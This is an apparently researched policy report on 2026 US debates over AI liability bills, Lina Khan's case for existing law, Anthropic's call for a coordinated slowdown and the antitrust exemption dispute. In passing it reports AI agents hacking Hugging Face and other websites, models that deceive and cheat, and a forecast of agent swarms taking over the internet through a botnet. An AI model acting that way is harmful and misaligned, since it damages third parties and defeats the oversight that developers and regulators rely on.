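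The bills would conflict if a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis. The AI LEAD Act would let the patient sue the developer, while the RISE Act would let the patient sue only the doctor if the developer had met that act's conditions. In the best-known lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, families sued after teenagers who had formed intimate relationships with chatbots killed themselves. Those teenagers used the chatbots directly rather than through a professional, so the RISE Act's safe harbour would not apply and the bills would not conflict.

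Neither bill has advanced. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* listed Durbin and Hawley's bill as in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed Lummis's as in the Commerce Committee. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed Durbin and Hawley's bill as introduced. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

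### New proposals in 2026

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Rachel Ventura introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which resembles the AI LEAD Act. The bill would cover lawsuits against developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. A business that uses an AI system would become liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

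The AI safety law that Illinois enacted that year instead requires large AI companies to prepare plans for reducing risk and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three states have thus chosen duties that companies perform in advance rather than a new right for victims to sue.

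The hacking incidents of 2026 brought more attention to liability in Congress. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause reckless damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face civil suits and criminal charges, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

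On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, who had helped draft one of the preemption bills, proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties are people who were never the developer's customers, such as the owner of a website that an agent hacked. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the bill as a draft and notes that Senator Maria Cantwell published a separate framework on catastrophic risks the same day.

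### Khan's case for existing law

Khan thinks enforcers need not wait for any of these bills. According to *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), she wrote on X on 13 September 2026 that "law enforcers already have authority to charge companies and their CEOs" for releasing dangerous, unvetted or defective products. She repeated her principle from the FTC that AI is not exempt from the law, and warned that talk of new legal regimes should not distract people from it. She developed the argument in an op-ed, which she discussed in an NPR interview on 1 October, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026).

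Her least obvious example was a 1934 Supreme Court decision, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* Keppel sold penny candy to children as a kind of lottery, with coins hidden in the wrappers of a few pieces. Children preferred it to ordinary candy, so competitors who thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble lost sales. The Court held that this was an unfair method of competition, though it was not a crime, because rivals would lose business unless they adopted a practice they were under "a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

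Khan sees the same pressure in AI. If one company skips a month of safety tests to release its model first, its rivals may skip their own tests to keep up. On her reading, the FTC could charge a company that behaves dangerously knowing it may push rivals to do the same. This would treat the race as illegal competition. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also worried about the race that September, but wanted the companies to slow down together.

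The precedent fits some of the facts. Like Keppel's competitors, an AI company with strict standards can lose customers to one with lax standards. It would be harder to identify which company started the race, since each leading developer can say it is responding to the others. Only the FTC can enforce this part of the law, so a person hurt by an AI system can't sue under it, and the agency's usual remedy is an order to stop.

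In a television interview on 4 October, Khan named other laws she thought applied: product liability, tort (the general law of wrongful injury, which includes negligence), consumer protection, public nuisance and computer security. George Stephanopoulos asked whether AI companies could be liable when they did not intend their agents to go rogue. According to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026), Khan replied that private plaintiffs were already raising the question in lawsuits, and that a company that saw a pattern of dangerous behaviour and kept developing its agents the same way had a serious problem. She compared this to the FTC's cases against companies with inadequate cybersecurity.

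This is a good answer for negligence, which doesn't require intent. A developer whose agent has already hacked five websites will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a sixth hack. It is a weaker answer for criminal charges. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that consumer protection and state tort law could hold AI companies responsible in civil courts, because judges have long adapted old principles to new situations. But he said hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Ohm's testimony supports Khan's claim about companies more than her claim about their chief executives.

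Khan didn't think existing law was enough. "Congress needs to legislate," she said in the same interview, and mentioned railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as risky technologies that the country had learned to govern. A drug company needs federal approval before it sells a medicine, and a power company needs a licence before it runs a reactor. If Congress followed those two examples closely, it would create the queue for approval that David Sacks fears. Khan did not say which features of those systems she would copy.

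Khan was clearer about self-regulation, which she called "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). On 29 September, AI executives had signed an accord at the White House with "layers of controls and audits" for companies to apply themselves. President Trump called it a constitution and said it was "morally" binding. Khan recalled that social media companies had also promised to police themselves a decade earlier, and said that Meta had then concealed evidence that its products harmed children.

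She also doubted the FTC's new investigation of AI companies. She noted that the agency's chair had said he followed Trump's decisions, and she found it hard to believe that executives who had just dined at the White House would receive credible subpoenas. Ten days later, the FTC sent long subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. This partly answers her doubt, but a request for documents does not commit the agency to bringing a case. Her argument for existing law is strongest where victims can sue without the agency's help.

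### Erickson's comparison with audits

On 18 September, five days after Khan's post, the conservative columnist Erick Erickson used liability to argue in The Patriot Post that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. He pointed out that Amodei had asked for outside audits in an essay that month without mentioning product liability. Erickson wrote that audits are "fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot", while liability grows with what a product does and so "would cost Anthropic".

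At the end of the column, Erickson discloses that he asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to connect the facts. He says Claude concluded that there was a campaign for regulatory capture and wrote everything above the disclosure, apart from a few edits. A chatbot asked to connect a set of facts will often produce a story that connects them, so Claude's conclusion adds little evidence, even though Anthropic made the model. The argument about costs doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a small example can test it.

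Suppose two chatbot companies each earn $20 a year per user. Each year one user in a million is seriously injured, and courts award $200,000 for each injury. Both companies must also pay $2 million for an audit.

| Invented figures | Small company | Large company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Cost of audit | $2 million (10% of revenue) | $2 million (0.01%) |
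| Injuries expected in a year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Damages | $200,000 (1% of revenue) | $200 million (1%) |

The column is right about these companies. Relative to revenue, the audit costs the small company a thousand times as much as the large one, while damages cost both the same share. Liability also gives companies a direct financial reason to improve safety. If the large company halved its injury rate, it would save $100 million a year in damages, but its audit would cost the same.

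Real audit laws weaken the contrast. The Illinois law applies only to large companies, so the small company in the table would pay nothing for the audit. The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption. A startup choosing purely on cost might therefore prefer an audit law like Illinois's to a liability law like the AI LEAD Act.

The small company also faces more risk than averages show. If injuries happen independently, it has a 37% chance of none in a given year and an 8% chance of three or more, which would cost at least $600,000. The large company's total will usually fall within about 6% of $200 million, so it can budget for that. Lawsuits have a partly fixed cost too. Defending a single case might cost $1 million whatever the company's size, which is 5% of the small company's revenue. The large company would face many more cases but could reuse the same experts and arguments.

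### Bankruptcy, insurance and proof

Liability works less well when a company can't pay. Suppose a startup with $10 million in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of helping someone do $500 million of damage. A safeguard costing $1 million would remove the danger. The expected damage is $5 million, so a company that could pay the full $500 million would buy the safeguard. But the startup can lose only its $10 million, which makes its expected loss $100,000, so it would expect to save money by taking the risk. If the damage happened, the victims would recover at most 2% of their losses.

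No company could pay the full cost of a pandemic, so the threat of damages deters companies much less in the cases that most worry the AI safety movement. This is the main argument for requiring precautions before release. SB 1047 would have required them and also let the attorney general seek damages.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that used an AI product can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. This helps victims, but it gives customers a reason to avoid small developers. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system from Google could ask the court to dismiss it from a lawsuit, because Google could pay. If it bought the same system from a startup that later failed, it might have to pay for the startup's mistakes, so a cautious hospital would choose Google. The clause could therefore give large companies the advantage that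 Erickson associates with audits.

Insurance could reduce this problem. A startup that paid a yearly premium would have a predictable bill, and its customers would know that an insurer could cover a claim. But neither Senate bill requires developers to carry insurance. An insurer would want to know how dangerous a model was before setting a price, and might demand an outside audit. The startup would then face the fixed cost again, although insurers competing for its business would have a reason to keep audits cheap. Catastrophes would probably be hardest to price because insurers have few past claims to go by, so policies might exclude them.

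Victims must also prove what caused their injuries. A teenager who dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot may also have been depressed or bullied. A criminal who attacks a power company may have used three AI models and a public manual, and each developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without its product. The conversations that might settle the matter are usually stored on the developer's servers, and although courts can order a company to produce them, this takes time. When Hawley suggested lawsuits at the Senate hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus told him that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that "the threat of litigation is a powerful tool" and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

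### Open-weight models under liability law

Erickson also argues that regulation would hurt developers of open-weight models, and names Meta, which has published open models, as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. These developers present a further difficulty for Erickson's comparison, because liability stays in proportion to revenue only if revenue grows with use. If the small company in the example published its weights and a billion people used them for free, the same rate of injury would mean 1,000 people hurt each year. Damages could reach $200 million, while the company's revenue might not rise at all.

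A developer sued over a model whose weights it had published would argue that other people had altered the model. The AI LEAD Act protects a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. Anyone who publishes weights today knows that some users will fine-tune away the safeguards, so a court might decide that the developer had anticipated the change and was not protected. The clause also covers only strict liability, so the victim could still argue that releasing the weights was careless.

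The bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. If a Chinese developer ignored this requirement and American courts could not reach it, an American startup that built on its open-weight model might have to pay for the model's defects. The startup would take on this risk in exchange for saving the cost of training its own model, the advantage Khan praised in 2024.

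### Disagreement among conservatives

Some investors on the right have recently cited liability as a reason not to regulate AI. Marcus (2026) reports in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* that Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded Palantir, made this argument in an interview that Sacks shared in September 2026. Marcus agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but disputes that this makes regulation unnecessary. He points to commercial aviation, which has both liability and regulation and, in his view, needs both. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban replied to Sacks that the argument assumes someone will either pass new laws for AI or work out how to apply existing ones.

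Cuban's objection puts Sacks in an awkward position. If courts already hold AI companies responsible, Khan is right about existing law. If they don't, lawsuits can replace regulation only after Congress passes something like the AI LEAD Act, which many libertarians oppose. Reason objected that both of Hawley's 2025 bills would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of maintaining American dominance in AI. Injuries also cost money, but the article doesn't compare that cost with the cost of precautions. Lummis's bill would allow some lawsuits and block others, relying on disclosure to make up for the claims it removes.

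Hawley has moved away from treating liability as a substitute for regulation. By 2025 he wanted both lawsuits and federal testing before deployment. At the hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026, he said that AI agents are products, and that if a recklessly made one shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, "the people who made it" should be responsible.

Roll Call reports that his position put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to keep up with China. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting and harm to children. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim of New Jersey said the country could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

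Hawley and most Democrats who support liability want it in addition to such standards, whereas Sacks and Lonsdale want it instead of them. Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the testing bill that he and Hawley had introduced, which would require Energy Department approval for the most advanced models, no matter how much their developers were prepared to pay in damages.

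## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption

Liability and testing laws apply to each AI company separately, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading developers slow down together, with the government's support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the plan would probably need an exemption. Within a month David Sacks, two writers on monopoly and the chair of the FTC had all attacked the idea.

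### September and October 2026

In June, an essay from the Anthropic Institute said that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026).

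In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building advanced AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

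In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which alarmed him. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

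He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
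3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed with Amodei. On 21 September, OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

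Some senators were already working on a narrower exemption. In July, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had backed a bill to let AI companies share information about threats. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. That effort began before Amodei's essay, so it is poor evidence that he started the campaign for an exemption with a sudden scare.

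By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI development. On 29 September the White House held its meeting with AI executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The administration responded more harshly to the exemption request in October. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company.

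### Why a slowdown agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means companies cannot defend them by explaining their purpose.

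Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause could fall into the second group. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI planned to release models in March but agreed to wait until September, their customers would spend six months with older products, and none of the companies would have to cut prices in response to a rival's new model. A judge might see little difference between this and three oil companies agreeing to pump less.

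A good motive may not make the agreement legal, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would have to argue similarly that competition in their industry is too dangerous. They could point out that the engineers banned bidding on every project, simple or complicated, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a test. Felstead adds that a court might be more sympathetic because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies.

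The risk depends heavily on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once someone has investigated the danger and the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Felstead's analysis of this scheme, with one suggestion from an antitrust expert, gives roughly the following range:

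| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| One company pauses by its own decision | Low, because it has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Companies develop safety standards through a standard-setting organisation | Probably manageable under current law |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
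| Companies formally agree to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A law orders companies to pause | Largely none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause works better if companies make firm commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be safer in court but would probably collapse once one company thought another was cheating.

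The consumer lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, tests how little evidence might be enough to show an agreement. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers can present this as an offer and an acceptance, since an illegal agreement need not be in writing. But Altman could have meant that OpenAI would act alone, and matching a rival's promise to admit evaluators does not limit anyone's output. Companies that already had a secret pact would also have little reason to ask publicly for permission to make one. If the consumers have only public statements, their case looks weak.

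An antitrust suit can be expensive to fight even when the case is weak, and a company that loses pays treble damages, or three times the loss it caused. If a court found that an agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month for a year, the companies would owe $1.8 billion for a $600 million loss. Felstead had warned in June that a company's lawyers might advise against a pause simply to avoid years of litigation. The first lawsuit came about a week after Amodei's essay, before anyone had announced an agreement.

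### What an exemption would add

The exemptions under discussion differed greatly in scope. A narrow one, like that in the Banks–Schiff bill, would let companies share information about threats. For example, Anthropic could warn Google that a criminal group had found a way to make chatbots help with a pathogen. Neither company would have to delay a product. The broad exemption that Law360 describes would let the companies agree on how fast to develop AI.

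Current law probably already allows much of the narrower kind of cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most of those who answered took a similar view, opposing a formal exemption but saying that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC's similar advisory opinions.

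One of these experts warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it when the technology changes, while an exemption passed by Congress might stay in force after it stopped making sense. The same expert cited the engineers' case in doubting that agencies or courts could lawfully weigh safety against a loss of competition. At least one respondent accepted that explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber invited only a small panel, but it chose people from across the political spectrum, and almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special rule for AI.

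The Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors before Felstead wrote in June. He wanted any new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Guidelines could reassure companies about lawsuits from the agencies, but they would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, including the four consumers, from suing. The best legal argument for an exemption is that Congress, unlike the agencies, can bar such suits. But an exemption would cover only American law, and Constantin notes that in Europe the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver.

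### The case for slowing down together

Amodei's critics on the left often accept his account of the problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom" and replies, "Yes, absolutely." But Paul Barrett, another critic, had written that Anthropic could simply slow down by itself. A small example with invented profits shows why it might not do so.

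| Yearly profit | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company slows down** | $10 billion each | Company $4 billion, rival $15 billion |
| **Company keeps racing** | Company $15 billion, rival $4 billion | $9 billion each |

If the rival slows down, the company earns $15 billion by racing and $10 billion by slowing down. If the rival races, the company earns $9 billion by racing and $4 billion by slowing down. Racing pays better in both cases, so both companies race and earn $9 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had slowed down. The public also faces more danger from hastily tested models. Felstead cites a paper on cooperation in AI development in which Amanda Askell and her co-authors described this as a collective action problem.

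Some evidence suggests that appeals to conscience do not solve the problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every AI developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. This does not prove that the developers were afraid of losing ground, since many may have thought the pause was pointless. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

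He thinks current models are different because they can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which lets researchers study those failures directly. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if the companies used the time for alignment research. He also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI.

A company that paused alone might not give the world any more time. The Anthropic Institute wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is", and that the public could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This argument is plausible but convenient for Anthropic, because it assumes Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Felstead observes that every developer may believe this about itself, and that such beliefs keep the race going.

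The table would describe an ordinary cartel equally well, which is a problem for Amodei. Two oil companies also earn more if both restrict supply, and each is tempted to cheat. A judge could not use the numbers to distinguish an AI slowdown from an oil cartel, which makes its members richer at their customers' expense. A slowdown would also hurt customers by delaying better models, but it might protect everyone from a catastrophe.

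Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is and how much the agreement reduces it. If a slowdown cost the public $50 billion in delayed benefits and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $100 billion, twice the cost. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, the gain would be $10 billion, a fifth of the cost. Antitrust judges have no special ability to make such estimates, and competing companies are not well placed to make the decision, which is a reason for Congress to make it.

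### A cartel, a moat and a ruse

Sacks called Amodei's plan a cartel. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. His reason was that the companies were asking for barriers to entry "that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

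Mark (2026) reports in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* that two Republican senators publicly opposed exemptions the same day. Meanwhile, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were holding a joint event in Washington to demand curbs on AI. Three days later, Erick Erickson, who preferred liability to compulsory audits, wrote in The Patriot Post that the companies should stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended".

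The left made the same accusation. On 7 October the Washington Monthly published an article by Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, part of its series on monopoly, that called the request for an exemption "a ruse" (Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). The two critics of monopoly and the FTC chair, whom President Trump appointed, reached nearly the same view of the companies three weeks apart.

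Ferguson's suspicion of the combination makes economic sense. An exemption alone might help challengers. If the leading companies halved their speed, a developer six months behind that kept going at full speed would catch up in about a year. A lasting cartel therefore needs a way to hold back newcomers, and licences or compulsory audits could do this, according to the fixed-cost argument. But an agreement sincerely meant to improve safety would also need to restrain newcomers, because it would achieve little if a less cautious company released the same dangerous model a year later. Both a selfish company and a worried one would therefore request the combination that Ferguson finds suspicious.

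His remarks and the accusation in the Washington Monthly led to different remedies. Sacks opposed any new AI regulator, and his ally Joe Lonsdale thought liability made one unnecessary. The White House preferred voluntary promises, like those six AI companies made in the 29 September accord. These included oversight by the companies' boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

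The accord also shows that the administration did not object to every kind of safety cooperation. Six competitors accepted common practices under it, and Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In effect, the White House accepted that part of his plan. The accord did not limit how quickly any company could improve or release a model, so it raised much less antitrust risk than his second step.

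Progressives objected to letting the companies police themselves. Hanley and Rao proposed a way to structure safety talks between companies "until real leadership arrives in Washington", treating them as a temporary substitute for government. Under public control, for example, officials could set the agenda, sit in on every meeting and forbid discussion of prices or release dates. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise argues that someone must ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Lina Khan's reading of the 1934 candy case would instead let the FTC act against companies that pushed their rivals to take risks, without requiring the rivals to agree on anything.

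A law that ordered companies to pause when a model failed a government test would divide the two sides. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem but the least likely in the near term. Barrett and other progressives who want democratically made rules could accept such a law if the companies did not write it. Sacks would see it as the "DMV for AI" he attacked in August.

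Both positions have drawbacks if Amodei is right about the danger. Sacks would block both the agreement and the regulation, leaving only lawsuits and company promises to restrain the race. The progressives, who did not trust the government in 2026, would wait until it became one they trusted.

### The evidence for capture

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Karpf notes that it was ahead in the AI race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, with talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company in first place gains more from preserving the current ranking than a company in fourth. Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that no company would lose by being careful, but critics can fairly reply that members of a cartel benefit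 in the same way.

Anthropic's interests conflicted, though. Investors who hope for a $30 trillion market want faster models, and few companies preparing to sell shares would announce that their industry's products might take over the internet. Trent answers that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing, because a warning about a product's power also advertises it. That could explain a vague warning more easily than it explains an offer to let outsiders inspect the company's training and report what goes wrong.

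In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf charges more specifically that Amodei was worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic went ahead with the IPO in November. This is good evidence that the company would not make certain sacrifices for the sake of caution. It is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, since people often fail to act on warnings they believe.

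The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, written before the September essay, compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process for generic medicines so expensive that none reaches the market. It mainly objects to his support for letting the federal government block models that fail independent safety tests, which could restrict open models. The comparison is a useful warning about who writes the tests. But Amodei's tests would also apply to Anthropic, and a generic copies a medicine that regulators have already approved, while the most advanced AI models are new and even their developers do not know everything they can do.

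Some critics look for evidence of capture in the safety movement's funding. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and has also been one of the largest donors to AI safety research. A group that depends on his grants might hesitate to criticise a company he has backed. But Moskovitz funded AI safety work before Anthropic existed, and a donor who feared AI could easily have chosen to fund both. The tie would matter more if safety advocates regularly defended Anthropic's proposals, but in October several of them attacked its draft federal bill as too weak.

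The dispute over METR concerns the evaluator's power as much as its money. Trent's title accuses Anthropic of wanting to "own the referee". METR also supplied some of the evidence for slowing down. It investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that the length of software tasks that AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. METR may gain influence and access if companies act on its findings, which is a reason for other researchers to check its work, though the same could be said of any inspector who finds a fault and recommends more inspections.

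Karpf's objection is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power. It sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, and a company that admits an evaluator voluntarily can later end its access. An evaluator that fears losing access may soften a report even if the company pays it nothing.

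METR would be more like a bank supervisor if the law guaranteed its access, let it report to officials without the company's approval and punished companies that ignored serious findings. Someone other than the company would also have to choose METR as the evaluator. Anthropic's October draft bill would not have met that standard because it let evaluators certify themselves.

None of this settles whether Amodei's warning was true, and some of his claims are easier for outsiders to test than others. The attack on Hugging Face involved a rival company, harmed a third company and was investigated by outsiders, so the evidence for it does not depend on trusting Anthropic. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development rests more on what the companies report about themselves, and Anthropic's interest is a good reason to want independent evidence.

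The botnet is a forecast. If METR's doubling time holds, the tasks that AI can complete alone will be about three times as long in six months and eight times as long in a year. That makes Amodei's concern reasonable, but the ability to complete longer software tasks would not automatically enable a swarm to control the internet, and the Anthropic Institute conceded that the trend might level off. Someone can take the danger seriously and still object to letting the companies that described it decide in private how fast they will compete.

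### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace development at the frontier. He writes that stopping or pausing AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit for itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

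The second essay relies on companies limiting their own speed and on a legal speed limit. These two arrangements carry the least antitrust risk because neither requires an agreement between rivals. The essay also addresses part of Karpf's complaint, because a law could give evaluators the backing that METR lacks. Much would depend on who set the limit, because if Congress let the leading companies choose a speed they could already meet, they would get many of the benefits of the exemption without needing one.

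In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. He criticises Amodei from the safety side for asserting with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law on testing or speed limits for AI development. President Trump, whose administration dismissed the exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors, could still veto such a law.

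## Sanders, Bannon and the joint call for curbs on AI

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei published his first essay on slowing down AI, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders, a Vermont independent, is a democratic socialist, and Bannon is a longtime ally of President Trump. Both distrusted the AI companies to restrain themselves and wanted the government to do it. In 2023, critics who shared this distrust had often dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a pretext for rules that would help the largest developers.

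### The steps before the assembly

At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley said that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. Transhumanists want to use technology to surpass human limits. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, accused the AI industry of planning "UBI-based communism", meaning a society in which people without jobs live on a universal basic income. National conservatives also objected to sexualised chatbots, attacks on Christian belief and rule by an unaccountable Silicon Valley elite.

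Some critics feared that AI would destroy humanity, but most of the complaints were about work, faith and family. A ban on sexualised chatbots would address one of these complaints, but not the risk that a model could help design a pathogen.

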